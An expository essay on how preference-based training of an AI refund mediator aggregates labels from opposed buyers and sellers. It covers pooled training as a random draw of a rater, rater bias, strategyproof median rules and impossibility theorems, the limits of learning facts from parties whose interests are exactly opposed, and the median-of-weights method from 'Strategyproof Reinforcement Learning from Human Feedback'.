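Suppose a lending system proposes either 9% or 12% interest on the same loan, and every borrower labels 9% as better while every lender labels 12% as better. If p is the share of labels favoring 12%, the score gap between the two rates is ln(p/(1 − p)). With equal numbers of borrower and lender labels, p is 0.5 and the gap is zero. With three lender labels for each borrower label, p is 0.75 and 12% leads by ln 3, about 1.10. With nine for each, it leads by ln 9, about 2.20. The gap would also be 1.10 if neutral experts had studied the loan and three in four had found 12% justified, so a developer who saw only the scores could not tell whether the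 lead came from expert judgment or from lenders supplying more labels.

### A model that behaves like a randomly drawn rater

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out what pooled training does for the people affected by the model. They describe each answer by a list of features, which for a refund proposal might include its size and the days until payment. A person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. For each question the model faces, let α be the difference in features between the two possible answers, and P the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

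ψ = average of α · (P − ½)

over all the questions it will meet. Multiplying a person's weights by ψ gives that person's gain or loss compared with a model that tosses a coin.

Pooled training fits the scores to maximize the probability of the labels. At the best fit, the average of α · (P − μ) is zero, where μ is the share of labels that favoured the first answer, so μ can replace P in the formula for impact. μ is also how often the first answer would win if a randomly drawn rater's label decided each question. The trained model therefore has the same expected impact as the random draw.

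In the lending example, drawing a rater at random produces the lenders' 12% three times in four and the borrowers' 9% otherwise, for an average rate of 11.25%. If a refund mediator chooses only between $0 and $100, and buyers and sellers supply equal numbers of labels, the average refund is $50, but every dispute ends at $0 or $100. The biases cancel only when averaged over many disputes. A merchant with thousands of sales therefore gets something close to the $50 average, while a buyer who complains once gets $100 or nothing.

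The result assumes that utilities are linear in the features and that the training questions have the same distribution as the questions the model gets later. The first assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can include the square of the refund, which allows for a party whose ideal refund is $70. The second fails if sellers settle the strong complaints before anyone rates them. The result also assumes that the model picks answers with the probabilities it learned. A policy optimised to pick the higher-scoring answer would charge 12% nearly every time.

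Wojtowicz and colleagues add that pooled training becomes strategyproof, meaning raters can't gain by lying, if labels contain no noise and raters always choose the answer they prefer. A false label then only makes the model choose the rater's less preferred answer more often. People reporting dollar amounts are tempted to exaggerate because a larger number moves the average more, whereas a label has the same effect however strongly the rater feels. But the raters are then honest only about what they want, so the mediator still learns nothing about the damage.

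Ignoring how strongly people feel can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose an answer saves each of nine merchants $1 and costs one buyer $500. If all ten label it, the model gives that answer nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any share of the achievable welfare can be lost this way. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers), because none had a small group with a strong preference against a large, nearly indifferent majority. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers would have been worse off with the trained model than with a coin toss. A dispute in which the refund matters far more to one party than to the other is closer to the worst case.

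### Errors that point the same way

If each side wins decisions in proportion to its share of the labels, the side that rates more often wins more often. A merchant with 2,000 sales can leave 2,000 ratings, while most of her customers leave one or none. The developer has to give the two sides equal weight on each kind of question, not only in total. If buyers supply 90% of the labels on phones and sellers supply 90% of those on furniture, the totals may be equal, but the mediator will learn to refund too much for phones and too little for furniture.

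Errors can also add up when the two sides are equal in number, if both rate a fair answer too low. Psychologists call a version of this the hostile media effect. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) through 5 (impartial) to 9 (biased in Israel's favour). Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9, pro-Arab students 6.7, and students with mixed or neutral feelings 3.8. The two sides also disagreed about what the coverage contained, as pro-Israeli students thought that 16% of the references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable, while pro-Arab students put the figures at 42% and 26%.

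Whether these errors cancel depends on the question. The two sides erred in opposite directions when asked which way the coverage leaned. The midpoint of their averages is 4.8, which is almost exactly impartial, though the neutral students would not have agreed that the coverage was impartial. If the two sides had been asked only whether the coverage was fair, both would have said no, and their errors would have added up.

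The same thing could happen to a mediator that asks each party to approve or reject its proposals. If the buyer thinks a fair refund of $40 favours the seller, and the seller thinks it favours the buyer, both will reject it. A $70 refund gets one approval, from the buyer. A reward model fitted to approvals would then score the $70 refund above the fair one, whereas a direct comparison of the two would have split the parties and shown no difference. The developer cannot treat two rejections as a sign of fairness either, since both parties would also reject a proposal that wasted their time and money.

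Vallone and colleagues expected the tendency to see hostile bias to matter in mediation and negotiation, but they did not test it there. They found no general tendency of this kind in their pilot studies with supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election, where few participants felt strongly about either candidate. In the Beirut study, the students who knew more about the crisis saw more bias, so well-informed parties cannot be counted on to be better judges of fairness.

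Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2017), in *The Politics behind Perceptions of Political Bias*, argue from the later literature that partisans judge a supposedly neutral party by the threat it poses to their side. They also suggest that partisans consider bias against their side more serious, and more in need of correction, than bias in its favour. This asymmetry could help a mediator. If the mediator awards $60 for a $40 loss, the seller will complain loudly and the buyer will say little, so the complaints correctly indicate that the award is too high. Complaints mislead when the award is already right and both sides complain, or when one side complains more readily about everything.

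Two parties with opposing stakes may also share an interest against a third. Suppose the mediator can blame the parcel carrier, which then pays the buyer $70 while the seller pays nothing. Buyer and seller will both prefer this to a $40 refund from the seller, whether or not the carrier damaged the item. Their labels now agree, and no finite score gap fits unanimous labels exactly under the Bradley–Terry formula, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else in the procedure stops it. The mediator is therefore most strongly encouraged to blame a party that gives no feedback.

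In earlier examples, too, a bias shared by two parties harmed a third. The Argentine banks that upgraded doubtful borrowers helped themselves and those borrowers but hurt other lenders who relied on the grades. When an eBay buyer and seller praised each other out of caution, they harmed the next buyer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that in pooled training, each party's influence already depends on who is in the pool of raters. The carrier has no influence. They propose a method that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare above a chosen floor, though a high floor somewhat lowers average welfare. This method could protect the carrier, but only if someone first finds out what the carrier stands to lose and includes it in the calculation.

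Finally, both sides may hold the same mistaken belief. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Americans estimated unemployment under Barack Obama, Republicans guessed higher than Democrats, but both guessed too high, so a balanced average would also have been too high. In the refund case, buyer and seller may both believe that a cracked casing lowers an item's value by $40, although second-hand prices show a drop of $25. If they shade their reports equally in opposite directions, the marketplace will arrive at $40, and nothing in the pattern of reports will indicate the error.

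### Partisans who want to be right

Several experiments with political partisans gave much more encouraging results than the averaging game. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked people factual questions that Republicans and Democrats tend to answer differently, such as how much the number of undocumented immigrants had changed in ten years. Participants saw the average answer of others in their own party and could then revise their own. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, and that the two parties' answers moved closer together even though neither saw the other's. Each group contained only one party, so opposite biases could not have cancelled within it. Instead, as Chuang and colleagues explain, people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them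 less, and so pulled the others toward the truth.

That mechanism would be unreliable in a dispute. The participants wanted accurate answers and gained nothing if a particular number prevailed, so those who held firm were probably the ones who knew the answer. A seller who holds firm at $0 may know that the item was undamaged when she sent it, or may not want to pay. In *Polarizing Echo Chambers Had an Unexpected Effect on Political Misinformation*, Becker told Sloat that the results do not show what would happen when controversy rather than accuracy motivates people. The Cyprus students also saw one another's answers and could revise them, but they earned money for pulling the result toward their own targets, and their answers went to the extremes.

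Mixing the two parties can also work. *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* reports an online experiment in which people interpreted climate information from NASA. Contact with opposing beliefs made both conservatives and liberals substantially more accurate and eliminated the difference between them. Showing the parties' logos or the other participants' political identities significantly reduced the learning. Buyers and sellers may therefore learn less from each other, since each knows that the other answer came from an opponent.

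*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested raters who never met, which is closer to how developers collect ratings. In the study, 1,128 Americans judged the accuracy of 207 news articles from the headline and opening lines. The average ratings of politically balanced groups were then compared with the verdicts of three professional fact-checkers who had researched the articles. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. When raters could see the publisher, 22 of them were enough for a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. A crowd of 26 would rate a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true 86% of the time. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of only Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced one.

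Allen and colleagues considered whether partisans might game such a system and thought it unlikely to matter. They argue that most Americans do not care enough about politics to distort their answers, and that those who do would probably distort them symmetrically, so a balanced average cancels the bias. Neither argument applies well to a refund. The raters in the study received a flat $2.25 whatever they answered, while the buyer and seller have up to $100 at stake. It is also doubtful that the two sides' distortions would be symmetric when one is a merchant and the other a one-time customer. Allen and colleagues note that the two American parties are about equal in size, and that a system in which people choose what to rate could be more open to coordinated attack than their study, in which the researchers assigned the articles at random.

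Wikipedia provides evidence from people who did choose their subjects. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) inferred editors' politics from how much they wrote on liberal and conservative topics, and measured each article's polarization by the variance of its editors' positions on a scale from −1 to +1. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles, and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science. A full unit is the difference between a team that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, so the differences between real teams are much smaller than those ratios suggest. The study is also observational, and better articles may attract a wider range of editors. One of the researchers told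 Scientific American that more polarized groups had lowered the quality of some pages.

Wikipedia's editors don't have their opinions averaged, though; they argue on each article's discussion page until some wording survives. Shi and colleagues found that polarized teams argued at greater length, had fewer toxic outbursts, and appealed more often to the site's rules, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. An editor who wants to slant a sentence needs a source that opponents can look up, so slanting is riskier for an editor than for a rater who clicks on A or B. Wikipedia's guidelines also tell editors to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, which would exclude or flag both the buyer and the seller.

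## Combining two ratings so that neither side gains by lying

A marketplace that cannot check the parties' claims and does not want to pay for honesty can still choose the rule that turns their two figures into a refund. Averaging the figures tempts both parties to exaggerate, because each extra dollar they report moves the refund. Some other rules remove that temptation if the parties' preferences have a simple shape.

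### The median with a fixed default

A party has *single-peaked* preferences over refunds if it likes one refund best and, on each side of that ideal, likes refunds less the farther they are from it. A buyer whose ideal is $70 must prefer $60 to $50 and $80 to $90, but he may rank $60 and $80 either way. A buyer who wants as much money as possible also has single-peaked preferences, with an ideal of $100.

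Suppose the marketplace asks both parties for their ideal refunds and pays the median, or middle value, of three numbers: the buyer's figure, the seller's figure and a default of $50 that it set in advance. If the ideals are $70 and $20, the refund is $50. The buyer wants a larger refund, but any figure of $50 or more leaves it at $50, and a lower figure reduces it. The seller wants a smaller refund, but any figure up to $50 leaves it at $50, and a higher figure raises it.

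If the buyer's ideal refund is $70 and the seller's is $60, the refund is $60, which is what the seller wants. The buyer would prefer $70, but whatever he reports, he cannot raise the median above $60, because the seller's figure and the default are both $60 or less. If their ideals are $30 and $20, the refund is $30, which is what the buyer wants. The seller cannot lower it, because the buyer's figure and the default are both at least $30.

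| Buyer's ideal | Seller's ideal | Refund if both are honest | Refunds the buyer could get by changing his report | Refunds the seller could get by changing hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $20 | $50 | $20 to $50 | $50 to $70 |
| $70 | $60 | $60 | $50 to $60 | $50 to $70 |
| $30 | $20 | $30 | $20 to $50 | $30 to $50 |

Each party in effect chooses from a range between the default and the other party's figure. If a party's ideal refund lies within that range, an honest report gets it that refund. Otherwise, an honest report gets it the nearest end of the range, which is the best refund available to someone with single-peaked preferences. Neither party can widen its own range by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that strategyproof ways of training a model on reported preferences have the same structure.

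Averaging also led to $50 when the buyer's ideal was $70 and the merchant's was $20, but only after both had exaggerated. If the buyer had honestly said $70 while the merchant said $0, the buyer would have received $35. Under the median, he gets $50 without having to exaggerate.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that use only each rater's ideal outcome, treat all raters alike, and never pick an outcome when everyone would prefer another. He proved that any such rule that is strategyproof must take the median of the reports and some fixed ballots, with one fewer fixed ballot than raters. With two raters, the only fixed ballot is the default, so that is all the marketplace can choose.

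A marketplace willing to overrule the parties even when they agree can use one more fixed ballot than there are raters, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). For a buyer and a seller, that makes three fixed ballots. Ballots at $20, $50 and $80 keep every refund between $20 and $80, even if both parties want $10. Three ballots at $50 always produce a refund of $50.

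Treating the buyer and the seller differently adds almost nothing. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives the general formula for rules whose fixed ballots depend on who reported what. For two raters, the formula reduces to two defaults, one for disputes in which the buyer names the higher figure and one for disputes in which the seller does. Buyers nearly always name the higher figure, so the second default would hardly ever matter.

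### Choosing the default

When the two figures lie on opposite sides of the default, the refund is the default. If the seller wants to pay less than the buyer asks, a default of $0 sets the refund at the seller's figure, and a default of $100 sets it at the buyer's.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) gives the midpoint some mathematical support. It shows that evenly spaced fixed ballots maximise expected welfare among strategyproof rules if every point on the scale is equally likely to be a rater's ideal and welfare depends on the distance from that ideal. For two raters, this means a default of $50. In a refund dispute, however, buyers' ideals cluster near the top and sellers' near the bottom. If cracked screens usually cost buyers about $35, then $35 is a more sensible default for them. The marketplace can set the default using any information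 except the two reports in the dispute. But if it uses earlier reports to estimate the usual loss, a merchant with thousands of sales has a reason to distort its reports.

As in the averaging game, the facts change the refund only if they move both ideals to the same side of the default. If a fair-minded buyer's ideal is $30 above the true loss and a fair-minded seller's is $20 below it, a default of $50 makes the refund $50 for every loss between $20 and $70. The marketplace still collects honest figures, and it may be tempted to average them. If they were $70 and $20, it would then pay $45 instead of $50. Parties who expect averaging will go back to exaggerating.

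The guarantee also disappears if preferences are not single-peaked, and *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that nobody can count on single-peaked preferences in practice. For example, a seller's insurer might cover the whole of any refund of $60 or more and nothing below that. The seller would most like to refund nothing, but she prefers $60 to $50. If the buyer says $70 and she honestly says $0, the refund is $50 and she pays it. If she says $60 instead, the refund is $60 and the insurer pays.

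### Options with no natural order

Many disputes are about more than a single number. A mediator might propose a refund, a repair or a replacement, and the parties could rank the three in any order, so the options don't lie on a scale that has a middle.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule picks one option from people's rankings without using chance, at least one of three things is true: somebody can sometimes gain by lying, one person always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes, or no more than two outcomes are possible. The theorem assumes that people may have any ranking, so it does not apply to Moulin's medians, where single-peaked preferences rule out many rankings.

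When a buyer and a seller have three or more possible options, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must therefore let one of them choose. A more even-handed rule can reward lying. Suppose each party strikes out its least favourite option and, if two remain, the mediator chooses a refund over a repair. Both parties like replacement least, but the buyer prefers a refund and the seller a repair. If both are honest, they strike out replacement and the buyer gets his refund. But if the seller pretends to like the refund least, she strikes it out, the buyer strikes out replacement, and only the repair is left. If the mediator chose repairs over refunds instead, the buyer could gain by pretending to like the repair least.

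The mediator could cut the list to two options beforehand, such as repair and refund, and order a repair unless both parties prefer a refund. Neither party can then gain by lying. But whoever draws up the list has already excluded a replacement, which both might have preferred.

Requiring less than strategyproofness doesn't solve the problem when there are only two parties. A designer might tolerate lies as long as the right outcome results whenever each party's report is the best reply to the other's. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) recounts a 1978 result by Hurwicz and Schmeidler for two people who may rank the options in any strict order. Under that result, any rule that meets this weaker standard and never picks an option when both people prefer another must make one of them a dictator. The impossibility disappears with three or more people.

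### Drawing a rater at random

If one party has to choose, a coin toss can at least decide which one. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the theorem to rules that turn rankings into lotteries. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of two types: rules in which only one person's ballot counts, and rules that can produce only two outcomes. One of his examples picks two options at random and chooses between them by majority vote. When a buyer and a seller disagree, the vote is always tied, so the tie-breaking rule decides the outcome.

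If the designer also requires that the rule never pick an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, then with at least three options the only possible rule is *random dictatorship*. This rule draws one rater with fixed odds and adopts that rater's first choice. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only when it is drawn, and then it alone determines the outcome. With two raters, the designer only has to set the buyer's chance of being drawn, and half is the obvious choice.

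Random dictatorship is fair in advance but often wasteful. Suppose the buyer values a refund at 1, a replacement at 0.8 and a repair at 0, while the seller values a repair at 1, a replacement at 0.8 and a refund at 0. A coin toss between their first choices is worth 0.5 to each, while a certain replacement is worth 0.8. Gibbard proved that no strategyproof rule can always avoid this kind of waste unless it makes one person a permanent dictator. Rankings alone cannot show when to compromise. If each party valued the replacement at only 0.2, their rankings would not change, but both would prefer the coin toss.

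Gibbard called his own examples unattractive and thought such rules grossly defective for community decisions. In a pure refund dispute, the draw gives a single buyer either $100 or nothing, as pooled training can, while the median of the two ratings and a $50 default gives the buyer $50 every time.

### Why the facts drop out

None of these rules makes the refund vary with the loss when the buyer always wants more and the seller always wants to pay less. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, trace the difficulty to the parties' preferences rather than to any particular rule. In their example, the judge in a personal injury trial wants compensation to equal the damage, but the plaintiff prefers more and the defendant less, whatever the damage. If neither can prove anything, any procedure the judge sets up is the same game after a small injury as after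 a large one, with the same equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only their own).

This does not yet settle the outcome, because a game can have several equilibria and the parties might play a different one for each loss. Suppose the marketplace pays any refund on which the two reports agree. If they disagree, it refunds $50 and fines each party $60. After a $40 loss, it is an equilibrium for both to report $40. A buyer who reported another figure would pay a net $10 instead of receiving $40, and a seller who did so would pay $110 instead of $40. Honest agreement is therefore possible after every loss. But agreeing on $90 after a $40 loss is also an equilibrium, and nothing in the rule makes the parties more likely to agree on the true figure.

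The fine works, as far as it does, because both parties want to avoid it. Even this limited success is impossible if one party's loss is always the other's gain. Under the *no-information result*, the average outcome cannot depend on the facts if both parties know them, their interests are exactly opposed, and making a report does not itself affect either party's payoff.

To prove it, let the buyer choose a message m and the seller a message n, each from a finite list, and let R(m, n) be the average refund the marketplace awards after receiving them. A message can be a number, a label or a complete plan for a long exchange of arguments, so the proof also covers procedures with many rounds.

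1. The table of refunds R(m, n) is the same for every loss. The marketplace does not know the loss, so its award can depend only on the messages. The parties can send the same messages whatever the loss was, and sending them costs nothing. The buyer's payoff is therefore R(m, n) and the seller's is −R(m, n), which makes this a zero-sum game with the same payoffs in every case.

2. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, such a game has a value v. The buyer has a strategy, possibly a random one, that gets him at least v on average whatever the seller does. The seller has one that holds him to at most v on average whatever he does.

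3. Suppose that after some loss the average refund were higher than v. The seller could then do better by switching to the strategy that holds it to v. If it were lower, the buyer could do better by switching to his. In equilibrium, then, the average refund is v after every loss.

Suppose the marketplace asks each party whether the damage was large or small. It refunds $80 if both say large, $20 if both say small and only $10 if they disagree, hoping to discourage buyers from exaggerating. After large damage, honest answers would produce a refund of $80, but the seller does better to say "small" and pay $10. The buyer then does better to say "small" too and collect $20, but then the seller would rather say "large" and pay $10. In the only equilibrium, each says "large" at random one time in eight, and the average refund is $18.75 whether the damage was large or small.

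Replacing the rule with a judge who hears the parties and then decides makes no difference, as long as the judge has only their claims as evidence. The result is also the same if only the buyer knows the loss. He can still secure at least v after each loss, and the seller can still hold the average over all losses to at most v, so the buyer must get exactly v after every loss.

The result concerns the average refund, so individual refunds can still vary, as in the example. Parties may tell the truth if their answers have no effect on the refund, but they would stop once the marketplace began to use the answers. If it can't use them, it might as well pay a fixed amount. When losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, a fixed refund of $50 differs from the true loss by $25 on average.

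The fair-minded buyer and seller are not a counterexample, because their interests are not exactly opposed and their ideal refunds change with the loss. The buyer's ideal is $30 above the loss and the seller's is $20 below it, so after a $40 loss both would prefer a $70 refund to a $100 one.

### What would let the facts back in

Each assumption in the proof can fail, and each failure gives a designer something to work with:

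- The parties may share some interests. Both lose if a cheap repair goes undone or if the dispute drags on. Even between advisers with opposite biases, the degree of opposition matters: Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that two extreme advisers reveal nothing, while a pair with at least one moderate can reveal something.

- The marketplace can add or remove money. Rewards and fines that do not pass from one party to the other mean that the two payoffs no longer sum to zero. As the $60 fine showed, this can make honesty stable without making it the only stable outcome.

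- Someone may check the reports later. If the marketplace inspects some returned items and penalises false claims, a report of $90 costs more after a $40 loss than after a $90 loss, so the game changes with the facts. A conscience has the same effect, which is why the shaded reports of $65 and $15 could still average to the true $40. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studies two informed parties with conflicting interests for whom bigger lies cost more, and finds that part of the information gets through.

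- The parties may have verifiable evidence, which they can withhold but not fake. A seller can show a dated photograph of an intact item only if she has one, so what she can send depends on what happened. According to Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, even very limited proof can be enough to reveal the facts. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that two parties can suffice if the designer can also threaten large payments, which never have to change hands in equilibrium. Tests can serve the same purpose. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that exactly opposed parties who choose experiments, instead of making claims, usually end up revealing everything.

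- The judge may know something independently. If the marketplace can see from the carrier's records that the parcel was dropped, its award can depend on the facts as well as on the messages, and the table of refunds is no longer the same for every loss.

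## Training a model on preferences that raters may misreport

A median or a random draw needs only one figure or ranking from each party. Developers training a mediator instead collect thousands of labels on proposals that differ in several ways at once, and they want a policy that also handles disputes nobody has rated. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyzes what happens when raters choose their labels to steer that policy.

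Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, the paper assumes that each rater values a proposal at a weighted sum of its features. A rater who wants to mislead picks false weights and labels every pair as if those weights were real. Unlike in pooled training, the developer knows who gave each label and fits separate weights for each rater.

### Pretending to dislike what the other side wants

Suppose the first feature measures what a proposal does for the buyer and the second what it does for the seller. Each party cares only about its own feature, so the buyer's true weights are (1, 0) and the seller's are (0, 1). The mediator can make one of two proposals:

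| Proposal | Features | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If the buyer and seller report their weights honestly, the developer adds them to get (1, 1) and chooses A. If the buyer reports (1, −1) instead, the sum is (1, 0), so A appears to be worth 1/2 and B 3/4, and the developer chooses B. The buyer's payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the seller's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the total falls from 1 to 3/4.

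The buyer labels truthfully with respect to his own feature but pretends to dislike what the seller wants. When two proposals are equally good for him, he would favour the one that is worse for the seller, whereas an honest buyer would label the pair at random.

Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't stop the buyer from gaining by misreporting. Let the seller's weights be (1/2, 1/2), so that A gives each party 1/2, while B gives the buyer 3/4 and the seller 3/8. A method that maximises the lower of the two payoffs chooses A. If the buyer reports (1, −1), A seems worth nothing to him, so the lower payoff appears to be 0 under A and 3/8 under B, and the method switches to B.

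When the developer adds up reported weights, one strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose ten raters each value answer A at 9.9 and answer B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 1. A is worth 99 in total and B is worth 1. B is also very long, but none of the raters care about length. The eleventh rater pretends to love long answers as much as the method allows, which makes B look worth 100 to that rater. The developer picks B, and the total value falls from 99 to 1. If the rater's real gain from B were only 0.01, the rater would still benefit from the same lie, and the total would fall to 0.01.

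A strategyproof method prevents such lies but limits the total benefit to raters that it can guarantee. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total. With one buyer and one seller, the limit is half.

The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It gives every answer its own feature, so that raters can rank the answers in any order, and assumes that each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and all others at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard's theorems show that the only such rules are those in which one person's ballot decides, those limited to two outcomes, and random mixtures of these. In the earlier case, the buyer likes a refund best and the seller a repair.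 If both value a replacement at 0.99, it is worth 1.98 in total, while letting either party choose, or tossing a coin, yields 1. A rule limited to two outcomes could include the replacement by chance, but with hundreds of possible compromises it will usually exclude the right one.

The bound doesn't lower the two parties' combined payoff in a pure refund dispute, because that payoff is the same whatever the refund. It can lower it when both parties have the same good second choice.

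### Taking the median of fitted weights

The paper's own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies a median to each feature's weight. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the rater was using. More labels make the region smaller.
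3. Pick one point from each rater's region and take the median weight for each feature. Different picks give different medians.
4. Score each possible policy by its average features, weighted by whichever of these medians makes that policy look worst. This is the pessimistic part, which guards against policies that look good only because of estimation error.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

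The method requires that the policy can set each feature independently. Formally, the average feature values that policies can achieve must fill a box with one dimension per feature. The best policy then pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so only the median's sign matters. If the median is negative, a rater who wants more of the feature can't make it positive by exaggerating, and claiming to want less could only hurt them.

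When features are linked, raters can again gain by lying. Take proposals A and B from before, and three raters with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The medians are (1, 1), so the method picks A, but the first rater prefers B. The other two outvote this rater on the second feature, but the rater holds the median on the first and can move it. Reporting (3, 0) changes the medians to (3, 1). A is now worth 2 and B 2.25, so B wins.

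Even with independent features, the guarantee is only approximate, because a developer who sees labels has to estimate the weights. If there are d features and each rater gives n labels, a rater can gain at most a constant times

κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and κ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the policies the developer might choose. Collecting four times as many labels halves the possible gain. κ is large if, say, some policies vary the speed of payment but the rater saw few pairs that differed in speed. It depends on which pairs the rater saw and not on the labels, so a rater who has to answer assigned questions cannot affect it. One who chooses which disputes to rate can.

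Raters may still exaggerate under this method. A rater who puts a weak positive weight on a feature may report a strong one so that estimation error does not flip the sign. The paper shows that this exaggeration does not weaken the bound on total welfare, because it only helps the method estimate the sign of that rater's weight correctly.

### What the median does with one buyer and one seller

Suppose the only feature is the size of the refund, and the buyer's true weight on it is +1 and the seller's is −1. The median of two numbers is usually defined as their midpoint, which here is 0. If the buyer reports +2 instead, the midpoint becomes positive and the mediator always refunds $100. If the seller then reports −3, the midpoint becomes negative and the mediator never gives a refund. Each party can therefore gain by exaggerating, just as when the mediator averages their reports.

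The proof avoids this by treating the median as one of the reported weights. But with only two reports, the developer must then choose either the lower one, which settles every dispute in the seller's favor, or the higher one, which settles every dispute in the buyer's.

A third set of weights solves the problem, just as a fixed default does for Moulin's median. It can come from a neutral rater, or the developer can write it in advance. Let the features be the refund in disputes over cracked screens, the refund in disputes over late parcels, and the speed of payment:

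| | Cracked screens | Late parcels | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | +5 | +5 | +2 |
| Seller | −8 | −8 | +1 |
| Neutral rater | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Median | +0.8 | −0.3 | +1 |

The mediator gives full refunds for cracked screens and none for late parcels, and it pays quickly. The neutral rater decides the refunds because the parties want opposite things, and neither party could change that outcome by multiplying its weights by a thousand. Both parties want quick payment, so they overrule the neutral rater on speed.

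If there are many raters, the neutral ones decide the contested features only when their number exceeds the difference in size between the opposing sides. With 110 buyers and 100 sellers, that takes at least 11 neutral raters. A seller who could register as several raters could therefore still win.

The example also shows that the method is coarse, since with linear payoffs it refunds everything or nothing for each kind of dispute. A developer could represent a neutral rater's ideal refund of $40 by adding the square of the refund as a feature, but the guarantee would no longer apply because no policy can set the refund and its square independently.

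Collecting more labels from the same buyer and seller would not bring the method close to the best total either. When everyone is honest, the bound on lost welfare has two parts. The first is of order k√(d/n), ignoring logarithms and the coverage of the data, and shrinks as each rater gives more labels. The second is of order √(d/k) and does not depend on n. It arises because the method uses the median of the raters' weights, while the best total depends on their average, and it disappears if all raters want the same thing. With two opposed raters, k stays at 2, so the bound guarantees very little even with a million labels.

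In the paper, the second part shrinks as more raters join. The argument assumes that raters are drawn independently from a population with few extreme weights, and it relies on their median weight approaching their average weight. The two can stay apart when raters fall into opposing camps. If 60% of raters are buyers with a weight of +1 and 40% are sellers with a weight of −2, the average is −0.2, which favours small refunds, but the median is +1, which favours large ones. Adding raters in the same proportions makes the wrong answer more certain. Neutral raters who hold the median don't fix this, and the model then learns their judgment instead of the sum of the parties' interests.

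### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer already has each rater's reported weights. They break the model's task into separate questions, each with two possible answers, and use the weights only to find which answer each rater would choose. The developer then settles each question by a vote.

The voting rule can differ from question to question, but an extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and a unanimous vote must make it certain. Majority rule meets both conditions, and so does ordering a repair unless both parties prefer a refund. Choosing each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes also meets them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such scheme is strategyproof. A false vote never makes the answer the rater prefers more likely, and it has no effect on the other questions.

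This is consistent with the 1/k result, whose proof uses a single question with many possible answers. Strategyproof votes can still lead to a poor total.

The proof requires a rater's total payoff to be the sum of her payoffs from each question. This condition would fail for a merchant whose account the marketplace suspends after ten refunds in a month, since one more refund matters far more to her after nine than after two. She might vote against her interest on one question to protect herself on another.

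### How strength of feeling lets lies in

If the developer counted only votes, the buyer's earlier lie would not change his vote between A and B, because it only exaggerates how strongly he prefers B. The buyer actually prefers B to A by 1/4, and the seller actually prefers A to B by 1/2. By reporting (1, −1), the buyer claims to prefer B by 3/4, which is enough to outweigh the seller's preference.

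If only the direction of each preference counts, he votes for B whether or not he lies. If a coin toss then breaks the tie, the expected total is 7/8, which is less than the 1 from honest weights but more than the 3/4 that resulted from his lie. The rater who pretended to love long answers would also get only one vote in eleven, so majority rule would pick A. Even drawing one vote at random would pick A ten times in eleven, for an expected total of about 90 out of 99.

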